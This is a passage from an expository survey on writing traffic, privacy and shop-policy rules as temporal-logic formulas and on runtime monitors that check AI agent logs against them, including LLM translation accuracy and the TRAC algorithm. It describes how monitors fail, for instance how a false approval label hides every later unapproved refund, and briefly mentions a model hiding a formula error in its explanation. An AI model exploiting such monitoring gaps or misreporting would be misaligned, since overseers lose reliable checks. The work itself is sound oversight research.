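Traffic law is a better fit for temporal logic because it mostly regulates movements that sensors can measure. For example, Section 4(1) of the German Road Traffic Regulation requires drivers to keep a safe distance from the vehicle in front. *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, 2020) translates this rule and eight other motorway rules into MTL.

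They began by collecting the relevant law, including court decisions and the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic. They then wrote a more precise version of each rule in ordinary language, so that lawyers could check it. For the distance rule, this version requires enough room to avoid a collision even if the vehicles ahead suddenly stop. If another car cuts in, the driver has a short time to restore the distance. Finally, they defined the propositions and assembled the formula. In simplified form, it must hold for every other vehicle c in sensor range:

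G((ahead(c) and not once[0, 3 s] cuts_in(c)) → safe_distance(c))

Here *ahead* means in front and in the same lane, *cuts_in* marks the moment a vehicle starts to cut in, and "once[0, 3 s]" means "at some step in the last three seconds".

The formula is short because most of the work is in *safe_distance*. Suppose a car travels at speed v, can brake at rate b and has reaction time r, while the vehicle in front travels at speed u and can brake at rate c. The necessary gap is then:

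v²/2b − u²/2c + vr

The first two terms compare the stopping distances, and the last is the distance the car covers before it starts to brake. Maierhofer and colleagues set b to 10 m/s², c to 10.5 m/s² and r to 0.3 seconds. If both vehicles travel at 100 km/h, the necessary gap is about 10 metres. With a reaction time of one second, it would be about 30 metres. Section 4(1) doesn't give values for b, c or r, or mention the three seconds allowed after a cut-in. The paper lists all four as "user-defined parameters".

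In *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues (2017) first wrote rules as formulas with abstract propositions such as "maintaining safe distance", then defined each proposition concretely. This lets a regulator who disagrees with a number in a definition change that definition and keep the formula.

Maierhofer and colleagues checked their rules on recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles, each several seconds long. Of these, 62.92% kept a safe distance, 77.92% kept to the speed limits, and only 36.56% complied with all eight rules tested. The safe-distance rule assumed a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, which suits a computer better than a person, and a longer reaction time could only lower the compliance rate. Every vehicle complied with the rules on stopping, turning round and forming an emergency lane, but only because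 the situations they cover never arose.

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Online legal driving behavior monitoring for self-driving vehicles*, did something similar for Chinese law. The chapter they analysed has 49 articles on traffic, 25 of them about how motor vehicles drive. They divided these into 93 more specific provisions and selected six articles to test. Some contain exact numbers. Others say that a driver changing lanes must not "impede" other vehicles, or that a turning vehicle must not "interfere" with traffic going straight ahead.

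To define these terms, Yu and colleagues counted a manoeuvre as a violation if it made the other driver brake noticeably or swerve, or if the gap was too small to be safe. They then looked for a threshold that would separate violations from harmless manoeuvres. For left turns, they required a difference of at least 3.4 seconds between the times the two vehicles would reach the point where their paths cross. For driving on a lane line, they allowed six seconds, because 99.04% of the lane changes in their data crossed the line within that time.

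They applied the rules to tens of thousands of recorded trajectories from highways and intersections:

| Rule | Source of the threshold | Share of checked cases in violation |
|---|---|---|
| Keep within the speed limits, including the minimum | the law | 95.06% |
| Keep the required following distance | the law | 84.46% |
| Do not impede others when changing lanes | driving data | 19.25% |
| Do not drive on a lane line | driving data | 4.04% |
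| Do not interfere with oncoming traffic when turning left | driving data | 1.85% |

The two highest rates are high because the highways were congested, so most vehicles could not reach the minimum speed or keep the required distance, which is at least 50 metres even below 100 km/h. The rate for lane lines is low partly because the threshold was set at a level that nearly all drivers meet. These rates therefore depend heavily on who chose the threshold, and they do not measure how law-abiding drivers are. The German and Chinese figures for following distance also do not show that German drivers are more careful, since a gap of 15 metres at just under 100 km/h would satisfy the German formula and break the Chinese rule.

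A threshold for a vague term will also misclassify some cases. When Yu and colleagues tuned the distance that a driver changing lanes must keep from the vehicle behind, the threshold they chose produced 160 false alarms and missed 8 violations, a false-positive rate of 24%. For left turns, they accepted 9 false alarms and 42 missed violations. They argue that a monitor meant for government enforcement should produce few false alarms, and the lane-change threshold is not very good by that standard.

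More recent work has applied such monitoring to automated vehicles. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports on a national competition in China, where a compliance monitor checked 20 driving systems as they drove on real roads with some virtual traffic added. More than half of the systems failed to yield properly to road users with priority, such as emergency vehicles and pedestrians at marked crossings. Experts confirmed the monitor's results.

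Nobody seems to have encoded a whole traffic code. In their survey, *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025) note that researchers often start with a subset because encoding everything is so laborious. *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, 2022), for example, covers German rules for intersections. Rules can also conflict, for instance when a car has to cross a line to avoid an obstacle. Some researchers therefore rank the rules, so that avoiding a collision takes priority over staying in the lane. Manas and colleagues also point out that signal temporal logic (STL) can measure how far a vehicle is from breaking a rule. This is useful for terms such as "sufficient" distance, although somebody still has to decide how much distance is sufficient.

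### Privacy law

A rule that a company may use personal data only after consent could be written like the refund rule, as (not use) W consent. This formula has the same flaw, because one customer's consent would cover everyone. Privacy rules therefore need first-order temporal logic, which can link each use to a particular person and kind of data.

Arfelt, Basin and Debois (2019), in *Monitoring the GDPR*, wrote parts of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in a first-order logic with time limits. Let p be a person, d a class of data such as "telephone number", and i a particular item of data. Three of their formulas, which must hold at every step and for every p, d and i, are:

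- Lawful processing, Article 6(1): use(d, i, p) → once(consent(p, d) or legal_grounds(p, d))
- Withdrawal of consent, Article 7(3): use(d, i, p) → (once legal_grounds(p, d)) or (not revoke(p, d) since consent(p, d))
- Erasure, Article 17(1): deletion_request(d, i, p) → F[0, 30 days] delete(d, i, p)

The operator "since" is a backward-looking version of "until". The second formula therefore requires that the person has given consent and has not revoked it afterwards, unless the company has other legal grounds. If a customer consents on Monday and revokes her consent on Tuesday, a company that uses her address on Wednesday without other grounds satisfies the first formula but violates the second. The item i matters for erasure because an airline passenger may want to remove his ex-wife as an emergency contact but keep his father.

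Small choices in such formulas can change who is in breach. Arfelt and colleagues also give two versions of a rule against using data after erasure. One forbids any use after the deletion request, and the other forbids any use after the deletion itself. A company that uses the data while the request is pending breaks only the first version.

US privacy laws contain similar rules. *Temporal Mode-Checking for Runtime Monitoring of Privacy Policies* (Chowdhury, Jia and colleagues, 2014) formalises one from the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which covers financial institutions. A bank that discloses a customer's non-public information to an unaffiliated company must have already notified the customer or must do so within 30 days. The formula includes the bank, the recipient, the customer, the message and the type of information, so a notice about one disclosure does not satisfy the rule for another.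 The researchers tested their monitor only on artificial traces.

Arfelt and colleagues, who had a real log, first sorted the GDPR's 99 articles and formalised parts of eight. Many of the others concern governments and regulators, or organisational duties such as appointing a data protection officer. Others regulate the content of a message. A log can record that a company sent a customer the required information, but a person has to judge whether the information was accurate and complete.

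Two of the provisions that Arfelt and colleagues formalised cannot be monitored because their formulas are liveness properties. The rule that a company must not keep data longer than necessary became "the company eventually deletes everything it collects". The rule that it may collect only necessary data became "the company eventually uses everything it collects". The researchers concede that the second formula is too strict, because an airline hopes never to use a passenger's emergency contact.

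Their log came from a foundation that awards grants to lawyers and architects. It contained 12,151 events from 587 applications between 2013 and 2015. No entry mentioned consent or legal grounds, so they had to work out what each type of entry meant. "Application received" counted as consent because applicants had to tick a consent box to submit the form. "Approve" gave the foundation legal grounds to use the applicant's account number, which it needed only to pay a grant.

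With these definitions, the monitor found 17 violations almost instantly:

- In seven cases, applicants submitted an account number before approval, and in another the foundation paid out a grant without any recorded approval.
- The foundation never deleted eight applications that the applicants had withdrawn.
- In one case, the log recorded a payment after the application had been marked complete and its data deleted.

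Arfelt and colleagues count both the undeleted applications and the late payment record as violations under a literal reading of the GDPR, though the first is a clear failing and the second looks like a clerical slip. The log predates the regulation, and the foundation had no duty to comply at the time. The researchers could not check whether the foundation respected people's right to see their data, because the log didn't record the relevant events.

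In *Consent verification monitoring* (2022), other researchers criticise the formula for consent because it leaves out the purpose of the processing, although under the GDPR people consent to specific purposes. The formula also treats every consent or withdrawal as covering data that the company has already collected. In *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification*, Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić (2024) give a version that includes the purpose. Whenever an application uses someone's data for a purpose, that person must have consented to the application using it for that purpose.

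*Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (Kahani, Barati and Addae, 2026) applies such rules to language-model agents. One example is a shop's customer-service agent that can issue refunds and send marketing emails. The shop lists the permitted purposes and assigns one to each tool. The agent may send a marketing email only if the application has recorded the customer's consent to marketing. A customer's remark that she consented yesterday does not count. The consent formula has no condition for withdrawal. The paper also gives formulas for purpose, erasure and the amount of data collected, but leaves out organisational duties such as reporting data breaches.

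In tests on four agents, Kahani and colleagues' monitor missed no violations when it received correct labels for the data in each message and tool call. When they randomly removed 10% of these labels, it missed up to 12% of violations of a given type, and when they removed half, it missed up to 60%. It still caught every breach of the purpose rule, because a tool's purpose comes from the shop's list and does not depend on recognising personal data in text.

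The right to erasure also creates a problem for the monitor, which must keep a record of who asked for deletion in order to detect that an agent has mentioned a deleted customer. *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* (2026) points out that logging is itself data processing under the GDPR. In 2022, Belgian regulators reprimanded an organisation for storing too much information about erasure requests in its logs.

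### Terms that need a decision first

Explicit ordering and deadlines were fairly easy to write as formulas in all of these laws, because "before", "until" and "within 30 days" correspond closely to temporal operators. Words such as "appropriate", "necessary" and "safe" have no close equivalent, so someone has to decide what they mean before a program can check them. For example, Article 20(1) of the AI Act requires providers to fix, withdraw, disable or recall a non-conforming system "as appropriate". A program can use a formula to check that the provider did one of the four, but not that the provider chose the right one.

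Sometimes the legislature decides what a vague term means. The GDPR requires erasure "without undue delay", and Arfelt and colleagues took their 30-day limit from a recital that allows at most one month. For German motorways, engineers had to choose the reaction time. For the rule that a company may collect only necessary data, Kahani and colleagues let the company list the data that each purpose requires. In their example of a shop, customer support needs an email address and an order number. Using a list makes the rule easy to monitor, and it would allow an airline to collect emergency contacts that it never uses. But a shop that added dates of birth to its list would also pass the check, so an auditor has to examine the list as well as the log.

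Hublet and colleagues argue that legal experts should judge whether a formula captures an acceptable reading of the law. DAPRECO, the largest formal version of the GDPR, has more than 900 formulas, and its creators say it covers most of the regulation. Lawyers have helped validate only a small part of DAPRECO. Hublet and colleagues found several inaccuracies when they converted some of its formulas into first-order temporal logic. They corrected these, but no legal expert took part in their study.

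## How is a rule in ordinary language translated into a formula, and how is the translation checked?

Even a short rule can have several reasonable readings, and each reading gives a different formula. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, quote a policy from a set of simulated customer-service tasks, under which the agent should "always first confirm the user ID" before it proceeds with any task. Let *confirm* mean that the agent confirms the customer's identity, and *task* that it performs a task such as looking up an order. The policy could then mean:

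1. One confirmation is enough for the whole session: (not task) W confirm
2. Every task needs a fresh confirmation: ((not task) W confirm) and G(task → X((not task) W confirm))
3. The agent must confirm the customer's identity in every session, even if no task follows: (not task) U confirm

Suppose the agent confirms one customer's identity, looks up her order and then issues a refund. Another customer only asks about opening hours, and the agent answers without confirming who he is. The formulas disagree about both sessions:

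| Session | One confirmation per session | A fresh confirmation per task | Confirmation in every session |
|---|---|---|---|
| confirm, task, task | satisfied | violated | satisfied |
| no confirmation and no task | satisfied | satisfied | violated |

These verdicts assume standard LTL. On finite traces, X is false at the last step, so the second formula would also fail in any session that ended with a task.

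Kamath and colleagues added the condition that the customer whose identity the agent confirmed must also own the order. None of these formulas has that condition, and without it a customer could confirm her own identity and then read a stranger's order.

Other small words cause similar trouble. Andresel, Mateis and colleagues (2026), in *LTLGuard*, give the example "every request is followed by a grant", where the grant could come in the same step as the request, the next step or any later step. They conclude that the right reading depends on what the rule's author meant.

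### Writing by hand and using patterns

Experts wrote the formulas for the GDPR and German traffic law by hand. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, note that such experts are scarce and expensive, and that they must repeatedly clarify the requirements with the people who set them. Many organisations therefore formalise only a few requirements, or none.

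Specification patterns make this easier. In 1998 Matthew Dwyer and two colleagues published a catalogue of patterns that recur in specifications, with a formula for each. Three common ones are:

| Pattern | Meaning | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absence | p never happens | G(not p) | The agent never sends a full card number |
| Response | q follows every p | G(p → F q) | The agent eventually pays every invoice |
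| Precedence | q does not happen before p | (not q) W p | No refund before approval |

The catalogue also lets the user limit a pattern to part of a trace. For example, G(r → G(not p)) means that p never happens once r has. A shop could use this formula to forbid marketing emails after a customer closes her account.

A manager can fill in the blanks of a pattern without knowing what W means, but only if the rule fits a pattern. Andresel and colleagues report that NL2LTL, a tool that matches sentences to patterns, correctly translated one of 36 hard sentences (2.7%). Another approach is to restrict the English. A tool called FRET translates requirements written in a structured language into metric temporal logic. Newcomb and Ochoa point out that engineers then have to learn the language and the cases it can't handle.

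### Lift, then ground

Language models accept free text, so much recent work uses them as translators. One common method has two stages, which researchers call lifting and grounding. Xiao and colleagues use it to write the rules for their supervision system. For the rule "no refund before a supervisor approves it", it could work like this:

1. The language model lifts the sentence to a formula with placeholders, (not prop1) W prop2.
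2. A fixed procedure binds each placeholder to a test from a list. It might bind prop1 to "the agent calls the refund tool" and prop2 to "the result of the approval tool contains *approved*".
3. The system translates the formula back into English for a person to review.

The second stage uses only tests on the list, so a program can evaluate every proposition in the finished formula. But a proposition can still be bound to the wrong test. If prop2 were true whenever the approval tool was called, whatever the tool returned, a refusal would count as approval. The rule would then be close to useless, even though its logical structure was correct.

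Some measures of accuracy miss this kind of error. *GinSign* (2025) distinguishes a score for logically correct formulas with placeholders from one that also requires the placeholders to be defined correctly. In *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation*, English and Walker (2025) found that existing systems lifted and translated sentences reliably but struggled with grounding. They argue that earlier tests inflated scores because the correct grounding was known in advance.

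The list of propositions may also be too short. *NeuroSTAR* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) translated Virginia's driving laws using a list of 352 propositions drafted by a language model. The law on aggressive driving describes several kinds of conduct, including speeding and following too closely, but the system reduced it to G(not aggressive_driving). This formula isn't exactly wrong, but almost all of the law's content then has to be built into the labelling function.

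### How accurate are language models?

In an early study, *TR2MTL*, Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke (2024) collected 50 traffic rules and wrote an MTL formula for each. They gave several language models two worked examples, had them translate each rule five times and took the majority answer. GPT-4 translated 73% of the rules correctly when the examples included step-by-step reasoning, and 44% when they didn't. The most common errors were wrong logical connectives, such as a misplaced "if ... then". The researchers had already replaced vague phrases with concrete ones and merged rules that referred to each other, so the models did not have to do the hardest legal work.

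Newcomb and Ochoa took 15 unstructured requirements from real software documents. Six models translated each requirement five times, and the researchers graded all 450 formulas by hand. GPT 5.2 was right on the first attempt 83% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro Preview 81% and Claude Opus 4.5 75%. With five attempts, each model produced at least one correct formula for 87% to 93% of the requirements, but someone would have to identify the correct one.

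The length of a requirement did not predict the errors well. Only 17% of first attempts succeeded on a rule that permits a manual override except under two conditions. A similar rule for the shop would be "the agent may issue refunds except while an account is frozen". The typical mistake gives:

- Wrong: G(not frozen → X refund)
- Right: G(refund → not frozen)

The first formula's condition is false while the account is frozen, so the formula allows a refund when the rule forbids one. When the account isn't frozen, the formula requires a refund at the next step, although the rule only permits one. Alechina and colleagues criticised the same confusion of permission with prediction in Governatori's formulas for the Privacy Act.

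Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, tested newer models on a much larger scale. They generated 1,475 formulas by computer, turned them into stiff English with fixed rules, and had three language models paraphrase the results, giving 5,900 sentence-formula pairs. With a few examples in the prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 translated 69% correctly and GPT-5.5 translated 67%. Accuracy fell as the formulas became more complex. Some nest temporal operators nine deep, which few business rules do. On an earlier benchmark with 43 simpler formulas, the two models scored 76% and 74%.

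Faulty test sentences caused some of the apparent errors. Bayat and colleagues reviewed the paraphrases that every model had got wrong, and rewrote 29.3% of all paraphrases. The corrections raised the average score by about ten percentage points.

Saha and colleagues found similar flaws in four older test sets. One sentence tells a robot to go first to one place, then to go to another and stay there. The official answer lets the robot visit the second place before the first, which they think does not account for the word "first". After they removed such sentences from two of the sets, their system's score rose from 88% to 96% on one and from 76% to 100% on the other.

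However, high scores on short sentences may not carry over to laws. Saha and colleagues had two language models, each at two levels of randomness, translate robot instructions averaging 9 words and Virginia driving laws averaging 273 words. All four formulas had the same meaning for 86.7% of the instructions but only 25.0% of the laws. Agreement doesn't prove that the formulas are correct, but if they differ in meaning, at least one must be wrong.

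Kamath and colleagues judged translations by their practical effect. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 translate a shop's written policy into specifications for Agent-C, their system for blocking actions that break a rule, and then used these to control a small model on the simulated retail tasks. The agent followed the policy every time and completed 42% of the tasks, the same results as with handwritten specifications. This is encouraging, but it covers only one translating model and one policy. The generated specifications also differed from the handwritten ones, often by adding unnecessary checks, and the test can't detect differences that matter only in situations the tasks don't include.

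AI companies have released stronger models since these tests, so the figures probably understate what language models can do now. Stronger models should make fewer logical mistakes, but when a policy is ambiguous, someone still has to specify which reading the shop intended.

### Checking a single formula

A wrong formula can be worse than none. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a checker with an incorrect formula can give false assurance by reporting no violation in an unsafe plan.

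Programs can detect some bad formulas. A parser rejects those that break the grammar of the logic. A satisfiability checker looks for a trace that makes a formula true. If there is none, nobody could comply with the rule. The checker can also test the formula's negation. If no trace satisfies the negation, nobody could break the rule. For example, suppose a translator uses the same proposition for issuing a refund and for recording it. "Every refund is eventually recorded" then becomes G(refund → F refund), which is always true because F includes the present step.

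It is useful to check that a formula is grammatical, satisfiable and not trivial, but a formula can pass all three checks and still not match the intended rule. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) reports that 86.2% of its system's formulas passed all three, while only 27.8% matched the intended rule.

A person has to check that the formula means the same thing as the rule, and back-translating the formula into English lets them do this without reading logic. In Bayat and colleagues' system, fixed rules turn each operator into a set phrase, such as "always ... holds" for G, and the user must confirm the resulting English before the system uses the formula. A language model adds an explanation, but the user's approval depends only on the fixed version. This seems wise, since a language model might hide an error by describing what the formula was supposed to mean.

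But the back-translation can be as ambiguous as the original. "No task happens until the agent confirms the customer's identity" doesn't make clear that one confirmation covers the whole session. Example traces expose such differences better. A manager who sees the session with one confirmation and two tasks can say whether it complies, even if she has never thought about the difference.

Saha and colleagues find such traces automatically. They convert each candidate formula into an automaton, a small machine that reads a trace and accepts it if the formula holds. They then subtract one automaton from another to find traces that some candidates accept and others reject. A language model judges whether each trace fits the original text, and the translators revise their formulas in response. The method relies on the assumption that judging one trace is easier than writing a whole formula. It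 misses any mistake that all the candidates share, because it only tests traces on which they disagree.

The Virginia laws had no official formulas to compare the translations with, so people looked at one of the shortest traces that violated each formula and judged whether it also broke the law. It did for 89 of 106 laws, or 84%. This test can catch a formula that forbids something legal but not one that allows something illegal, because people examined only traces that the formula rejects.

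### Checking rules together

Rules that make sense individually may conflict. Suppose the shop has these two:

- The agent must grant every refund request: G(request → F refund)
- All sales are final, so there are no refunds: G(not refund)

A satisfiability checker would not detect the conflict between the two rules, because a trace in which nobody asks for a refund satisfies both. It would detect the conflict only after someone adds the formula F request, which requires a customer to ask at some point. When the customer asks, the first rule requires a refund then or later, but the second forbids one at every step, so no trace satisfies all three formulas.

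With dozens of rules, it also matters which ones cause a conflict. Xiao and colleagues search for every minimal unsatisfiable core, meaning a set of rules that conflict but would stop conflicting if any one of them were removed. They ignore a core if its rules can never apply at the same time. For example, a rule for weekdays and a rule for weekends may require opposite things without causing a problem.

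A conflict can also indicate a bad translation. Andresel and colleagues gave their system three requirements: every request must be granted, requests will not be granted, and some request will be made. The checker correctly reported a conflict. When they changed the second requirement to "no request shall be granted", the system translated it as G(not request), which means that nobody ever makes a request. The checker still reported a conflict, but now between this formula and F request, which means that some request will be made. An engineer who looked at the core could see the mistake. With two other wordings, one version of the system translated each requirement correctly but joined them with "or" instead of "and". This made the combined formula satisfiable, so the checker would no longer find the conflict.

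### Whose reading counts?

Some critics object to formalisation even when the logic is correct. Researchers in machine learning fairness use the term "formalism trap" for the mistake of treating a mathematical definition as the full meaning of a disputed social concept. Whoever writes the formula for a product rule settles a question that the text left open, perhaps without noticing. For example, a shop may prefer one identity check per session because it is quick. A customer whose account is hijacked halfway through a chat would prefer a check before every task, but she probably has no say. Alamdari and colleagues cite research showing that AI audits rarely involve the people whom a system has harmed.

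In LTLGuard, a system built by Andresel and colleagues, the choice of reading can be hard to notice. The system looks up similar sentences in a store of past translations and shows them to the language model as examples. One test sentence, "Whenever a and b do not hold, c holds eventually", could apply when at least one of a and b is false, or only when both are. The system chose the first reading when the store contained a near-identical sentence, and the second when it didn't. When the researchers edited that sentence's stored formula, the new translation changed to match. Whoever maintains the examples can therefore decide how the system reads later rules.

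The usual reply is that someone has to interpret the rule anyway. If a company leaves it in English, an employee or a language model interprets it anew for each case, perhaps differently on different days, and often without recording how. A formula fixes one reading in advance, which others can examine and dispute. Alamdari and colleagues recommend formal languages when it is important to understand the user's intent precisely. They also cite a call for auditors to use explicit, verifiable criteria instead of asking vaguely whether a system is "fair" or "safe".

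I find this reply convincing for rules about order and timing, but it assumes that people can read the formula.

 

It isn't safe to assume that people who use LTL read its formulas correctly. Greenman and Saarinen noted that nobody had investigated how users misunderstand LTL, despite its growing use, so they ran three written surveys and a talk-aloud study with researchers and learners. People outside the field will need back-translations and example traces at least as much as specialists do. They also need the definitions of the propositions. If a shop publishes (not task) W confirm but doesn't say what counts as a task, an outsider can't tell whether the agent may read out a delivery address before it confirms who is asking.

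## How is the log of an AI system checked against a formula?

A labelling function decides which atomic propositions are true at each step of the log, and a monitor then evaluates the formula on the resulting sequence of labels. The monitor uses only the labels, so if the labelling function misses a refund, the verdict is the same as if the refund had never happened. Alamdari and colleagues divide the work this way because, in their tests, language models recognised single events better than patterns spread over many steps.

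### Labelling with fixed tests

An ordinary program can check whether many propositions about tool calls are true. In ContrAgent, the supervision system by Xiao and colleagues, every proposition is a fixed test that such a program can run. Some tests check, for example, whether the agent called a certain tool, whether the tool's result matches a text pattern, or whether the caller holds a permission. Others compare a number, such as a refund amount or the number of calls so far, with a limit.

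Such tests take little computing and give the same answer every time, but they cover only what a program can find in the record. For one set of simulated customer-service tasks, Xiao and colleagues wrote 37 rules that a program could check from tool names, arguments and the order of calls, leaving out rules that depended on facts in the company's database.

A fixed test can also measure the wrong thing. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) gave agents arithmetic problems and a calculator that sometimes returned a wrong number, then labelled the traces with fixed rules. Under one rule, they labelled a result as verified if the agent sent the calculator the same expression again.

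A human reviewer agreed with this rule on 67 of 81 traces, or 82.7%. But the reviewer found no verification in 75 of the 81, so a rule that always returned "no" would have agreed more often. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was only 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement. In 12 of the 14 disagreements, the rule wrongly counted a repeated call as verification, for example when an agent was stuck in a loop.

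Another rule checked the agent's final answer against the correct one, and the reviewer agreed with it on all 67 traces compared. The reviewer could see the automatic labels, which makes agreement more likely, but two annotators who could not see them also agreed with the rule on every trace in their sample. The two annotators barely agreed with each other about verification, so no labelling function could have matched both annotators' labels. The shop would have the same problem with a proposition like "the agent checked the customer's claim", however carefully it wrote the test.

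Formatting causes smaller errors. One of Adeniji and colleagues' rules parsed "200-142-16" as the numbers 200, −142 and −16, so it did not detect that the agent had reused the number 142.

### Labelling with a language model

Alamdari and colleagues give the example of a rule that an agent must greet the customer warmly and state its identification number before it says anything else. A program can search for the number, but no text pattern defines warmth, so a language model can read the message and decide whether the greeting was warm.

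To measure how well this works, they gave language models the text of an action and a proposition, and asked whether the action satisfied it. Some prompts included examples. They compared the answers with exact labels, which a program computed from the state of the simulated world. The agents delivered packages by truck, cooked meals in a text game called TextWorld, and carried out school science experiments in ScienceWorld. The accuracies were:

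| Labelling model | Trucks | TextWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

In the trucks domain, the largest models did no better than the small ones, which suggests that they lacked information rather than ability. For example, one truck rule requires a loading area to be free. Whether it is free depends on everything the agent has loaded and unloaded so far, which the text of a single action doesn't contain. Alamdari and colleagues note that a labelling function often needs the history as well as the latest output. The much stronger models released since then still can't recover facts missing from their prompts or events missing from the log.

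### How labelling errors add up

Even a labelling function with an accuracy of 98% or 99% is likely to make mistakes in a long log. Suppose it reports a refund at 1% of the steps where there was none, and that its errors are independent. Over 100 such steps, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. In a session without an approval, a single false alarm permanently sets the verdict on the refund rule to "violated". To reduce the chance of a false alarm over 100 steps to 5%, the shop would need an error rate of about one step in 2,000.

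Real errors are probably not independent. A model that labels "I'll look into your refund" as a refund may do so every time the agent uses the phrase. The false alarms then cluster in fewer logs, so a given log is less likely to contain one, but the affected logs may contain many.

The effect of an error also depends on the formula:

- A false *refund* before approval makes a compliant agent look like a violator.
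- A false *approval* permanently satisfies the refund rule and hides every unapproved refund that follows.
- A false *paid* clears all the invoices that are still open.
- A missed *paid* leaves an invoice open until the next payment.

An auditor needs the false positive and false negative rates for each proposition, because an average accuracy combines them all. It also seems sensible to use fixed tests for refunds and payments, where the record of tool calls is clear, and to use the language model only for propositions like "the greeting was warm".

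### Progression step by step

Once the labels are ready, the monitor can evaluate the formula by progression, rewriting it after each step. Bauer and Falcone (2011), in *Decentralised LTL monitoring*, give the rules for this. Let σ be the set of propositions that are true at the current step, and let P(φ, σ) be the formula that remains after it:

- P(p, σ) is true if p is in σ, and false otherwise.
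- P(not φ, σ) = not P(φ, σ). For "and" and "or", the monitor likewise progresses each part separately.
- P(X φ, σ) = φ
- P(F φ, σ) = P(φ, σ) or F φ
- P(G φ, σ) = P(φ, σ) and G φ
- P(φ U ψ, σ) = P(ψ, σ) or (P(φ, σ) and φ U ψ)

The rule for W is the rule for U with W in place of U. The method works because a trace satisfies φ exactly when the trace without its first step satisfies P(φ, σ), where σ is the set for that step.

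The shop's refund rule is R = (not refund) W approval. At step 0 of the example log, no proposition is true, so P(approval, σ) is false and P(not refund, σ) is true. The remaining formula is "false or (true and R)", which simplifies to R. At step 2 the supervisor approves the refund, so P(approval, σ) is true and the whole formula becomes true.

The invoice rule, I, is G(invoice → F paid). When the invoice arrives at step 1, the part inside the brackets progresses to F paid, so the remaining formula is "F paid and I". The agent now owes a payment and must also pay any later invoice. The payment at step 4 makes F paid true, so only I remains.

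| Step | True at this step | Left of the refund rule | Left of the invoice rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing | R | I |
| 1 | invoice | R | F paid and I |
| 2 | approval | true | F paid and I |
| 3 | refund | true | F paid and I |
| 4 | paid | true | I |

If the agent had issued the refund at step 2, before any approval, both P(approval, σ) and P(not refund, σ) would have been false, making the remaining formula false.

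The monitor needs to simplify the formula as it runs. If a second invoice arrived at step 2, the rules would produce "F paid and F paid and I", and the formula could keep growing with each invoice unless the monitor removed the duplicate. In the worst case a formula can double in size at every step, but Bauer and Falcone report that simplification usually keeps it under control.

### TRAC, witnesses and resets

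Alamdari and colleagues built these two steps into an algorithm called TRAC, short for Temporal Rule Assessment and Compliance. At each step, TRAC:

1. passes the input to the AI system and receives its output
2. calls the labelling function on the history so far
3. progresses the formula
4. adds an entry to a "witness" if the formula has changed
5. reports "violated" if the formula is now false, "satisfied" if it is true, and "not violated or satisfied yet" otherwise.

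For an audit, the inputs and outputs come from a log instead of a running system.

The witness is a list of the steps that led to the verdict. Each entry contains the step number, the input, the output, the true propositions and the remaining formula. In the example, the witness for the refund rule has one entry, the approval at step 2, because the formula changed only at that step. The witness for the invoice rule has two entries, the invoice and the payment. An auditor who doubts a reported violation may therefore need to read only one or two steps of a thousand-step log. If the step recorded as a refund only mentions refunds, the auditor can dismiss the alarm.

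The witness doesn't help with events that the labelling function missed, such as a refund, because they leave no entry. It also doesn't show why the function assigned a label. Adeniji and colleagues recommend that evaluators keep the evidence for each label, along with any human correction.

Basic TRAC gives no new information after its first verdict of "violated" or "satisfied", because a formula that has become true or false never changes. Alamdari and colleagues therefore also define TRAC with reset, which restores the original formula and clears the witness after each such verdict. This version can count repeated violations, and a single labelling error no longer determines the verdict on the rest of the log.

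But resetting can change what a rule means. In the example log, the approval at step 2 satisfies the refund rule, so TRAC with reset restores R. When the agent issues the approved refund at step 3, the restored formula has no record of the approval, so the verdict is "violated" even though the agent did nothing wrong.

The shop can avoid this by defining the proposition *approved* to mean that a supervisor has already approved the refund, so that it stays true at every later step. The rule G(refund → approved) then works as intended. No finite log can satisfy the rule permanently, so only a violation triggers a reset.

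Resetting can also erase unfinished duties. If the shop joined its two rules into one formula, a premature refund would reset both, and the monitor would no longer track that the courier was still waiting for payment. TRAC can prevent this by progressing each rule separately.

### Soundness and late verdicts

Alamdari and colleagues prove that TRAC is sound if its labelling function never assigns a wrong proposition or omits a relevant one. Soundness means that TRAC reports "violated" only if no continuation of the log can satisfy the formula, and "satisfied" only if no continuation can violate it.

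None of the language models tested was a perfect labelling function, so the theorem doesn't guarantee correct verdicts on real logs. It does show that progression itself adds no false verdicts, so if TRAC wrongly reports a violation, either a label is wrong or the formula doesn't match the rule.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that TRAC reports every violation as early as possible. Suppose the shop adds a rule that the agent makes no payments after a dispute begins, G(dispute → G(not paid)), and joins it to the invoice rule. An invoice arrives, and at the next step a dispute begins. What remains is:

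F paid and G(not paid) and the two original rules

The formula requires the agent to pay eventually and also never to pay, so no continuation of the log can satisfy it and the correct verdict is "violated". Progression handles the two requirements separately and doesn't detect the contradiction. If the agent pays, the formula becomes false and TRAC reports the violation late. If the agent never pays, TRAC reports "not violated or satisfied yet" for as long as the log continues. Logicians therefore call progression incomplete.

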